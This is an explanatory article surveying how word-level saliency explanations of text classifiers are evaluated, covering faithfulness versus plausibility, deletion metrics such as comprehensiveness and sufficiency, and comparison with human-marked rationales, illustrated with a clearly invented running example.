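# Metrics for evaluating explanations of text models: diagnostic properties, word-deletion measures and the missing standard

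## What is a word-level explanation, and what would make it good?

A text model is a computer program that takes a piece of writing and returns either a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or more text. Most text models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and inspecting those numbers does not reveal why a particular review was labelled positive. A word-level explanation is an attempt to show why a model produced a particular output. It gives each word of the input a saliency score, also called an attribution, which represents how much the word contributed to the output. Strictly speaking, the scores belong to tokens, the words or pieces of words into which a model splits its input. The scores form a heat-map when they are shown as colours over the text. The highest-scoring words alone form a rationale, a set of words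 presented as the reason for the output.

Such explanations are most useful when a model is right for bad reasons, which its accuracy alone doesn't reveal. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. The paper's explanation technique (a procedure that produces saliency scores) showed that one prediction relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

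The benefit depends on how accurately the scores describe the model, and different techniques can give contradictory scores for the same sentence. Researchers have therefore proposed many metrics, numerical measures of how good an explanation is, but as of late 2026 there is no agreed standard.

Suppose a sentiment model receives "slow start but a superb finish" and returns "positive" with probability 0.90. An explanation technique has to divide the credit for that 0.90 among the six words.

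### Where the scores come from

Gradient techniques came to text from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the inputs and the size of each weight shows how much its input matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one input x a linear function approximates it:

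S(x) ≈ w · x + b

S is the score for the class, b is a constant, and w holds the derivatives of S with respect to each part of the input. Saliency takes the absolute value of those derivatives, so a high value marks a place where a small change would move the output a lot. InputXGradient multiplies each derivative by the input value. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes how the derivatives are computed by discarding negative values during the backward pass through the network's rectifier units.

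All three share the weakness of the linear approximation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The network correctly classified it as very negative. It classified "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive, so the first clause must have caused the negative classification. Yet the saliency scores emphasised only the second clause. Li and colleagues suggested that first derivatives are too rough a guide where the model is strongly non-linear.

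Another complication with gradients in text is that a word enters the network as an embedding, a vector of dozens or hundreds of numbers, and the gradient has one entry for each of them. These entries have to be reduced to a single score, usually by taking their mean or their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The choice can change how words rank. Suppose one word has the gradient vector (3, −3) and another has (1, 1). The second word ranks higher by the mean (1 against 0), but the first ranks higher by the L2 norm (about 4.2 against 1.4). The L2 norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the label from one that counts against it.

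Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured the effect of this choice by planting artificial words that determined the label during training, then counting how many each technique ranked at the top. For BERT, a widely used Transformer model, plain gradients with the L2 norm recovered at least 99% of the planted words in seven of nine test settings and 87% in the worst. With the mean instead, they recovered between 34% and 46%. The L2 version's high recovery did not carry over to an LSTM, an older recurrent design, where it found only about half of the planted words in six of the nine settings.

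Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. On a Transformer that judged whether one sentence follows from another, InputXGradient averaged 0.796 over their quality measures with the L2 norm and 0.364 with the mean. They conjectured that averaging so many values smooths out the differences. That can hardly explain the whole gap, since plain Saliency averages just as many values and its score fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. Cancellation between positive and negative entries, as in the toy vectors above, may explain more of it, because Saliency in its original form takes absolute values, which cannot cancel.

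Perturbation techniques change the input and leave the model's internals alone. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a blank placeholder and records how far the output moves. Shapley value sampling uses a rule from game theory for sharing credit, in which a word's score is the average difference it makes when added to each possible subset of the other words. Six words have only 64 subsets, but the number doubles with every added word, so in practice the technique samples a fixed number of subsets at random. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the choice of placeholder among the unresolved limits of the Shapley approach.

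Simplification techniques replace the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly near a single input. LIME, the technique behind the newsgroup example, deletes random sets of words from the text, runs the model on each resulting copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words were present, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the saliency scores, and they depend on how many copies are used. In one of the harder tests by Bastings and colleagues, on long film reviews, LIME's recovery of the planted words rose from 44% with 100 copies to 70% with 1,000, but barely rose further with 3,000.

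Many text models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each input word a weight, with the weights summing to one. The weights determine how much of each word's internal representation is passed on. Because the model already computes these weights, they can seem like ready-made saliency scores.

### Faithful, or merely plausible

A good heat-map could mean one that looks sensible or one that is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.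 A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

An implausible explanation can be valuable if it is faithful. The word "Posting" is an absurd reason to label a text atheist, and the developers needed to see that the model was relying on it. A technique tuned to produce sensible-looking highlights might have hidden this. Some techniques gained their early reputation partly from how their output looked. *Striving for Simplicity* commended Guided Backpropagation for producing cleaner pictures than its predecessor, which supports its plausibility.

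Jacovi and Goldberg drew some rules for testing from this distinction. People should not judge faithfulness, since anyone able to do so would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Tests should not rely on the correct labels for the task, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. They also ruled out testing faithfulness by measuring whether users perform better with the explanation. In their fictional example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its predictions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, calls such practical help utility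 and treats it as a third, separate quality.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent definition of faithfulness in the work they surveyed, but they identified three assumptions behind the tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a technique that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. The second is that a single model makes the same predictions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them in the same way. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other.

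Heat-maps need the last assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg reported without endorsing, and it is shaky. In "slow start but a superb finish", the word "but" expresses no sentiment. If it matters, it does so by shifting weight from the phrase before it to the phrase after it, and a single number attached to "but" cannot represent that shift. Atanasova and colleagues objected to the assumption about models, arguing that similar predictions can come from different reasoning.

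The dispute over attention is typical of such arguments. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took a negative film review in which a recurrent network had put high attention on the word "waste". They then constructed very different weights that emphasised "was", and the network's output stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. The two sets of weights can't both identify the word responsible for the output. Attention weights also agreed only modestly with gradient scores over a large set of film reviews, with a rank correlation of 0.37 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was about 0.65 in a much simpler network that only averaged its word representations.

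Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that the constructed weights did poorly on a diagnostic test they designed. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, were still contesting the formal arguments against attention as explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg objected to calling an explanation technique unfaithful because it departs from the model on some input. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so such an input will always exist, and a patient critic could reject every technique this way. Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted in 2016 that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and had asked only that LIME match the model's behaviour near the input being explained.

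Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring how faithful a technique is, rather than judging it either faithful or unfaithful, so that people could tell when it is faithful enough to use. Faithfulness might vary by model and task. For example, a technique could work well for classifying sentiment in film reviews but badly for question answering. It might also vary across inputs, so that a user could rely on the explanations for one kind of sentence and disregard them for another.

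Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree seems right, but a degree is harder to establish because it requires a scale and a reference point, while a single counter-example is enough to refute a claim of perfect faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition as a challenge to the field.

### No true explanation to compare with

Researchers can test a sentiment classifier by comparing its answers with labels, but they have no equivalent for testing an explanation. Even if they can inspect every weight in the network, there is no agreed way to work out from the weights that "superb" mattered twice as much as "finish". According to Sun, the model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Bastings and colleagues list proxies that include human reasoning, gradients, the model's internal activations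 and changes in its predicted probabilities. These led to conflicting advice about which technique to use. Planted words provide a known answer, but only for a model that has been artificially made to rely on them.

Suppose two techniques explain the 0.90 for the invented sentence. Explanation A ranks "superb" first and "finish" second, while Explanation B ranks "superb" first, "but" second and "finish" third. A tester can feed the model parts of the sentence and note the probability of "positive" each time. These figures are invented too.

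| What the model receives | Remaining text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | slow start but a superb finish | 0.90 |
| Everything except "superb" | slow start but a finish | 0.45 |
| Everything except A's top two words | slow start but a | 0.30 |
| Everything except B's top two words | slow start a finish | 0.20 |
| Only A's top two words | superb finish | 0.97 |
| Only B's top two words | but superb | 0.80 |
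| Nothing | (empty) | 0.50 |

Most people would probably prefer A, since they would underline "superb finish" themselves. That preference is evidence of plausibility and has no bearing on whether this model used "but". The tester can judge that only from the right-hand column. Deletion metrics, the usual proxies for faithfulness, turn such a column into a score.

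## How do deletion metrics score an explanation?

Deletion metrics share one idea: if a model relied on certain words, taking those words out should change its output more than taking out words it ignored. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this into a procedure for image classifiers. They used a heat-map to rank small square regions of a photograph, then overwrote the top-ranked region with random pixels and recorded the classifier's score for its original label. They did the same to the next region, and carried on for 100 steps, by which time they had replaced 15.7% of the image. A good heat-map should make the score drop early and steeply. To put a number on the drop, they averaged it over all the steps and called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

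AOPC = [sum of f(x₀) − f(xₖ), for k = 0 to L] / (L + 1)

Here f is the classifier's score for the label, x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k regions have been overwritten, and L is the number of steps. Samek and colleagues also overwrote regions in random order. This gave them a random baseline, the score an explanation would get if it contained no information about the model. The gradient heat-maps did worse than this baseline on one of their three photograph collections.

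Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, applied the procedure to text. Their network sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They deleted words by replacing their embeddings with zeros, and tracked the network's accuracy as they deleted more. They compared squared gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the words. The technique can give a word a negative score, which marks it as evidence against the topic.

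Arras and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words first from posts that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy fell faster with both techniques than with random deletion, and fastest with relevance propagation. On misclassified posts, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first, which should be the words that counted against the right topic. Accuracy rose with relevance propagation. With squared gradients, the deletions had less effect than random ones, because squares, like L2 norms, have no sign, so the lowest scores mark irrelevant words. Most later metrics kept only the test on top-ranked words, so they don't directly measure whether an explanation finds the words that count against an output.

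### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two best-known deletion metrics for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. The metrics themselves don't use the human markings directly. Nor do they use the correct labels, which Arras and colleagues had relied on when they computed scores for the true topic. They need only the model's own predicted class. Write m(x) for the probability of that class when the model receives the text x, and r for the rationale:

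comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r only)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model lost confidence when the rationale was removed. A low sufficiency score means the rationale alone was nearly enough to reproduce the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a more sufficient rationale gets a lower score.

For the invented sentence "slow start but a superb finish", Explanation A's rationale is "superb" and "finish", and Explanation B's is "superb" and "but".

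| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |

B does better on comprehensiveness and A on sufficiency because "but" matters to this model only when there is a slow start to override. Removing "but" and "superb" leaves "slow start a finish", which scores only 0.20. In the fragment "but superb" there is nothing to override, and "finish" would raise the score more than "but" does. B therefore contains the words whose removal most weakens the prediction, while A contains the words that come closest to producing it alone. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which still uses both measures, describes this as a contrast between necessary and nearly sufficient evidence. Both are reasonable to ask of an explanation,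 and a tester who reports only one score has decided between A and B by choosing the metric.

The two metrics can also rank real techniques differently. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed averaging gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, using points close to actual words. They tested this technique against older ones by removing or keeping the top 20% of words. On a BERT classifier of short film-review sentences, one version of it beat the older GradientShap on comprehensiveness, by 0.292 to 0.225, but did worse on sufficiency, where lower is better, scoring 0.374 to GradientShap's 0.333. Sanyal and Ren wrote that their technique came out ahead on all the metrics in eight of nine settings, including this one, but the sufficiency figures in their table don't support the claim.

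Either measure can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the rationale was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive. This happens in practice, but the values are usually small. Sanyal and Ren, for example, recorded −0.009 for one technique on long film reviews. Negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text. A's sufficiency is −0.07 because A leaves out "slow start", which lowered the probability in the full text.

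It is less clear that negative sufficiency should be rewarded. Under the rule that lower is better, A's −0.07 beats the score of a rationale that reproduces the original 0.90 exactly. But the full input also contained "slow start", and the 0.90 reflected evidence both for and against the label. A rationale can improve its score by leaving out the evidence against the label, so sufficiency partly measures how one-sided the rationale is. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) gives the range of the averaged measure as 0 to 1, which excludes A's score and several of the scores published with ERASER.

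### Turning scores into a rationale

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are calculated from a set of words, but most explanation techniques give every word a score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore kept the k highest-scoring tokens, and set k for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales. The film reviews in their data average 774 tokens, and annotators marked about 9% of the training text, so k is roughly 72.

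That number depends on the annotators' instructions. DeYoung and colleagues had some of the reviews marked again by people who were told to include all the supporting evidence, and the marked share in the validation set rose from 7.5% to 19.1%. A tester using the fuller markings would remove more than twice as many words, even if the model and the explanation stayed the same.

Keeping only the top k words also discards most of the information in the scores. Words with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 count the same if both are in the top k, and their order within the rationale makes no difference.

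As an alternative to a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues averaged over five. They removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and adapted the AOPC formula from the image work:

AOPC comprehensiveness = [sum of m(x) − m(x without rₖ), for k = 0 to 5] / 6

rₖ is the rationale at the k-th cut-off, and at k = 0 nothing is removed. The sufficiency version keeps rₖ instead of removing it. Averaging over the cut-offs recovers some information about the ranking, because a word near the top appears in more of the rationales. It also gives most of the weight to small deletions, since three of the five cut-offs are 10% or below.

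Small details of the calculation can change the score. The k = 0 term for comprehensiveness is always zero, so the formula divides the sum of five differences by six. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, divide by five instead, which raises every score by 20%. This is harmless within one study but misleading for anyone comparing scores across papers.

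Rounding matters more in short texts. One percent of a six-word sentence is 0.06 of a word. Suppose A's third-ranked word is "but" and B's is "finish", so both explanations have the same top three words, and the model gives 0.25 to the remaining words, "slow start a". If the tester rounds up, the five cut-offs remove one, one, one, two and three words, and the averaged comprehensiveness is 0.43 for A and 0.45 for B. If the tester rounds down, they remove zero, zero, zero, one and three words. Both explanations then get 0.18, because the two-word rationales, the only ones on which A and B differ, are never tested. Real datasets also contain texts this sensitive to rounding. The texts in e-SNLI, the ERASER dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, average 16 tokens, so the 1% and 5% cut-offs are both less than one token.

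### The first ERASER results

DeYoung and colleagues tested the averaged metrics on a BERT network with an LSTM and an attention layer on top. They compared scores from three sources with random scores averaged over ten runs. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2019, but later work adopted the format.

| Source of the scores | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
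|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, and DeYoung and colleagues remarked on how well it did. But LIME, like the metric, works by deleting words and recording the change in output, so it ought to do well on a deletion test even if some other technique describes the network's inner workings more accurately.

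Attention did poorly on these metrics. On e-SNLI, its comprehensiveness was barely above that of random scores, and its sufficiency was worse than random. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, its comprehensiveness was 0.037, against 0.034 for random scores. But attention scores agreed with the human markings better than LIME's did on most of the datasets, which fits the suspicion that attention is more plausible than faithful.

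These numbers mean little without the random row. Text length helps explain why LIME's sufficiency is far worse on e-SNLI (0.389) than on film reviews (0.093). Keeping the top 20% of a 16-token text leaves about three tokens, and almost any three tokens will lose most of the prediction, as the random score of 0.487 shows. A long film review repeats its verdict many times, so a small fraction of the words can preserve it. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) also warned that deletion curves aren't comparable between classifiers, because removing words can affect different classifiers very differently.

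The metrics revealed little about explanations where the model was bad at its task, because it had learned little from the words for an explanation to find. Two of the datasets have documents of several thousand tokens, too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older kind of word embedding. The classifiers had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.43 and 0.47. On both datasets, every comprehensiveness score was between −0.002 and 0.046.

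DeYoung and colleagues didn't compute deletion scores for models that first select a rationale and then classify the text from that rationale alone. They regarded such models as faithful by construction, since the part that makes the prediction receives none of the other words.

### Flips, correlations and log-odds

Several other measures use the same deletions but summarise them differently. Some of them need actual scores, so suppose A gives 0.5 to "superb", 0.3 to "finish", 0.1 to "but" and zero to the rest, and B swaps the scores of "finish" and "but". The table gives the results for the running example, using Chan and colleagues' abbreviations for the first four measures.

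| Measure | Better if | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does deleting the top word flip the decision? (DFMIT) | 1 (yes) | 1 | 1 |
| Fraction of words deleted before a flip (DFFOT) | low | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Correlation with the effects of single deletions (CORR) | high | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Monotonicity (MONO) | high | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Log-odds change, top two words | low | −1.10 | −1.50 |

DFMIT, the simplest metric, checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the label. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.45 and changes the label to "negative", so any explanation that ranks "superb" first gets full marks. The ranking of the other words doesn't affect the score, and neither does the size of the change in probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.51 therefore scores zero, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 gets full marks.

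A larger weakness appears when the evidence in a document is redundant. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, studied networks that put attention weights on the sentences of a document. In 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither setting the largest weight to zero nor setting a random sentence's weight to zero changed the decision. They suggested that the evidence is often spread across a document. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough. DFMIT gives every explanation of such a document a score of zero, however accurate it is.

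DFFOT handles redundancy by deleting words from the top of the ranking down until the label changes. A and B tie again at one word in six, because they differ in how they rank the words after the flip, which the measure ignores.

Deletion metrics go back to Serrano and Smith, who removed attention weights rather than words and rescaled the remaining weights. Ideally they would have compared each ranking with the smallest set of weights whose removal flips the decision, but the number of possible sets doubles with every weight, so they compared rankings with one another. If one ranking regularly flips the decision with fewer removals, the other is a poor guide to importance. Gradients did better than attention on this test. For ten of their 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer removals than the attention ranking in more than half of the test cases.

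Some inputs never flip, because the model gives the same label even after every word is removed. Serrano and Smith dropped these cases from the analysis, while Chan and colleagues scored them as 1. If a technique flips half of the inputs after removing 20% of the words and never flips the others, its average is 0.2 under Serrano and Smith's rule and 0.6 under Chan and colleagues'.

The ordering of techniques can also change with the model. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports the average fraction of tokens that must be deleted to flip a prediction on short film-review sentences. For a BERT classifier, ranking words by the effect of omitting each one required deleting 29% of the tokens, against 51% for integrated gradients and 64% for InputXGradient. For an LSTM, the figures were 25%, 20% and 24%,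 so omission went from the best of the three by a wide margin to the worst by one percentage point.

CORR uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The tester deletes each word by itself, records how far the probability falls, and correlates the falls with the saliency scores. Suppose the model gives 0.95 without "slow", 0.60 without "but", 0.45 without "superb" and 0.85 without "finish", and stays at 0.90 without "start" or "a". The fall for "but" is six times the fall for "finish", so B's scores, unlike A's, match the falls almost perfectly.

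CORR doesn't account for how words work together. If a review says "superb, magnificent", removing either word may change nothing because the other remains. An explanation that credits both would then get a poor correlation, even though the model depends on the pair. Word omission, which is occlusion with the word deleted instead of blanked out, also passes automatically. Its scores are the same falls that CORR uses, so the metric compares a set of numbers with itself. The correlation is exactly 1 for any model, unless the falls are all equal.

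Monotonicity, despite its name, is another correlation. The tester deletes words one by one from the top of the ranking, without restoring any, and pairs each word's score with the probability just before that word is deleted. If the important words come first, high scores should go with high probabilities. Under A the probabilities are 0.90, 0.45, 0.30, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50. Under B they are the same except for the third, which is 0.20. The last two figures, also invented, are the model's probabilities for "start a" and "a", which contain no sentiment.

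That return to 0.50 lowers both correlations but has nothing to do with the quality of the explanations, since a model with two classes will often drift back towards an even split as the text runs out. B even scores slightly worse than A because its second deletion took the probability lower, which also gave it the better comprehensiveness. Because CORR and MONO are correlations, they also ignore the overall size of the effect, so neither would change if every deletion moved the probability a hundredth as far.

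The log-odds change takes a ratio where comprehensiveness takes a difference. As Sanyal and Ren define it, it is

log [m(x without r) / m(x)]

averaged over the dataset, with blank padding in place of the removed words. For A this is log(0.30 / 0.90) = −1.10, and for B it is log(0.20 / 0.90) = −1.50. The name is misleading, since odds would compare the probability of the class with the probability of the alternatives, and the formula only compares two probabilities of the same class.

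For a single sentence, log-odds change and comprehensiveness always rank two explanations in the same order, provided that the tester removes the words in the same way for both. The rankings can differ once the results are averaged, because a few sentences on which the probability falls almost to zero can dominate the log-odds average. A fall from 0.90 to 0.09 has the same log ratio as a fall from 0.09 to 0.009, but the differences are 0.81 and 0.08. In Sanyal and Ren's results on RoBERTa, a BERT variant, one version of their technique did slightly better than integrated gradients on log-odds (−0.756 against −0.738) but slightly worse on comprehensiveness (0.218 against 0.222). The logarithm isn't necessarily the cause, because they padded the removed words for one measure and deleted them for the other. The comprehensiveness formula in their appendix also has its two terms the wrong way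 round, so anyone who implements it as written would get negative values where their tables have positive ones.

The measures also differ in how much computation they need. Comprehensiveness at one cut-off takes a single extra run of the model, and the averaged version takes five. CORR takes one run for every word, which is about 774 for a typical ERASER film review, and DFFOT can take as many. DeYoung and colleagues cited low computation as an advantage of their approach, but it requires someone to choose the cut-offs.

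### How many words to remove

Researchers have made that choice differently. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) follows Sanyal and Ren in using 20% alone. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) uses 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. At 100% the whole text is removed, so every explanation gets the same score. With cut-offs this far apart, two papers can both report comprehensiveness when one has measured the effect of deleting a few key words and the other the effect of deleting most of the text.

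A fixed number or percentage also does not depend on the scores, so the cutoff may fall between two words with nearly equal scores, or the rationale may include words that the technique scored as unimportant. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) proposed choosing k separately for each text and technique. In this method, k is the number of peaks in the scores along the sentence. A word is a peak if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and above the sentence average.

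They tested this on e-SNLI with six techniques and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The number of peaks averaged 4.5 for one perturbation technique and 7.3 for integrated gradients. Human annotators had marked four words on average, so the rule gave rationales of roughly human length without using annotations. That would be useful for the many datasets that have no annotations, where ERASER's way of setting k isn't available.

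Their evidence concerns agreement between explanations, not deletion scores. For every word that at least one technique selected, they took the share of techniques that selected it, and then averaged over the words. This average rises with k simply because all techniques agree completely once k is the length of the sentence. With fixed k, perturbation techniques and plain gradients agreed best with each other and with people in most comparisons. With peaks, that advantage disappeared, mainly because integrated gradients and InputXGradient improved. Much of the benefit came from avoiding a k that was too small. For InputXGradient, peaks raised agreement by 0.10 compared with a fixed k of 1, by 0.02 compared with 4, and not at all compared with values above 5.

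A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), noted that earlier ways of choosing k for each text did not explicitly account for negative scores. Choosing words at peaks also breaks up phrases, and Kamp and colleagues acknowledged that their rule finds isolated words, while people tend to mark several together.

If a tester applied the rule to deletion metrics in the running example, B's scores would have two peaks, "but" and "superb". A's would have only one, "superb", because "finish" is next to it and scores lower, so it doesn't count. Comprehensiveness would be 0.70 for B and 0.45 for A. The gap would increase from 0.10 to 0.25, mostly because the tester would delete two words for B and only one for A.

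## Are words marked by people a fair reference?

A tester can also judge an explanation without deleting anything, by comparing it with a human rationale, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. Suppose an annotator marked "superb" and "finish" in "slow start but a superb finish". Explanation A ranks those two words first, so it agrees completely with the annotator. Explanation B ranks "but" above "finish" and agrees less, although removing its top two words lowered the invented model's probability more than removing A's did.

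### Measuring agreement

DeYoung and colleagues thought that demanding an exact match would be too harsh, because one extra token spoils the match but usually not the meaning. ERASER therefore gives partial credit. Token F1 combines precision, the share of the explanation's words that the annotator also marked, with recall, the share of the annotator's words that the explanation includes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

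With two-word rationales, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5.

Intersection-over-union (IOU) F1 compares spans, which are unbroken runs of words. The tester divides the number of tokens that two spans share by the number in either, and counts a match if the result is more than 0.5. Precision and recall then count matched spans instead of words. A's rationale is the single span "superb finish", the same as the annotator's, so A scores 1. B's rationale has two spans, "but" and "superb". The span "superb" shares one token out of two with "superb finish", which gives exactly 0.5. That is not a match, so B scores 0. If the rule were "at least 0.5", B would score 0.67.

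Token F1 and IOU F1 can rank real systems differently. DeYoung and colleagues trained a model that first selects words and then classifies the text using those words, once with human markings to guide the selection and once without. On film reviews, the unguided version had the higher token F1 (0.322 against 0.285) but a far lower IOU F1 (0.012 against 0.124), probably because it picked scattered words where people had marked phrases.

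Both measures need a fixed set of words. Average precision uses the whole ranking instead. The tester goes down the ranking and, at each word that the annotator marked, notes what share of the words so far are marked ones. The average of these shares is the score:

A: (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1.00

B: (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83

B loses points because its second marked word, "finish", comes third. Atanasova and colleagues used the mean average precision (MAP), which is the mean of this score over all texts in a dataset. They computed the saliency scores for the correct label, presumably because the annotators were justifying that label. When the model is wrong, MAP is therefore computed on an explanation of a label the model didn't choose.

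DeYoung and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the ranking. AUPRC is usually close to average precision, but the two can differ when scores are tied. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical trial reports, attention had an AUPRC of 0.506, against 0.014 for random scores, and a comprehensiveness of −0.002. The high AUPRC may be an artefact of ties, rather than a sign that attention gave an explanation that people would accept but the model ignored. If every token had the same attention weight, the curve would have only two points: a precision of 1 at zero recall, by convention, and a precision of about 0.013, the share of marked tokens, at full recall. The area under a straight line between them is 0.507, whereas average precision for the same ties would be about 0.013. Attention's AUPRC of 0.525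 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, is also suspiciously close to a half.

### What random scores achieve

B's 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, because a random ordering of the six words scores 0.53 on average. This random baseline depends mainly on how much of the text people marked, as the data from Atanasova and colleagues show.

| Dataset | Tokens per text | Marked tokens | Share marked | MAP of random scores |
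|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 49% | 0.573 |
| e-SNLI sentence pairs | 27.4 | 5.3 | 19% | 0.297 |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 7% | 0.079 |

A MAP of 0.6 on tweets is barely better than chance, while the best MAP of any technique on film reviews, 0.193, is more than twice the random score. On ERASER's multiple-choice common-sense questions, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.594, higher than gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544).

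A score can be well above the random baseline without reflecting anything the model learned. Atanasova and colleagues also computed MAP for untrained networks with random weights. On e-SNLI, gradient scores from an untrained LSTM reached 0.410, compared with 0.502 after training and 0.297 for random scores, so more than half of the advantage over chance existed before training. Word position might explain some of this early advantage, since the e-SNLI annotation rules allowed marks only in the second sentence for one of the three labels. On film reviews, training raised the LSTM's score only from 0.106 to 0.108.

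### How far annotators agree

It makes little sense to expect an explanation to match one person's markings better than another person's markings do. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.618 on BoolQ to 0.854 on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, and they described all the values as substantial or better.

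These figures probably overstate how well the annotators agree. On BoolQ, film reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own vote. Only two people marked each film review, so a majority presumably needed both of them. Each person would then have marked every word in the majority rationale, which would explain the recall of 0.989. Precision was 0.693, which suggests that about three in ten of the words one person marked were not marked by the other. The FEVER figure comes from just 24 documents. Evidence Inference has no figure because doctors marked each document only once, taking 31 minutes on average.

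Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Annotators who only have to mark enough evidence to justify a label can stop at the first clear sentence, and two careful people may stop at different ones. Suppose a review praises a film at the start and again at the end. If the annotator stopped after the first passage, an explanation that highlights the second gets no credit, even if the model relied on it. The exhaustive markings in ERASER reduce this problem because annotators had to mark all the evidence. The instructions also affect the random baseline. Random scores reached an AUPRC of 0.259 on ERASER's film reviews, compared with a MAP of 0.079 on the reviews above, which come from the same collection. This is probably because people had marked much more of the text in ERASER.

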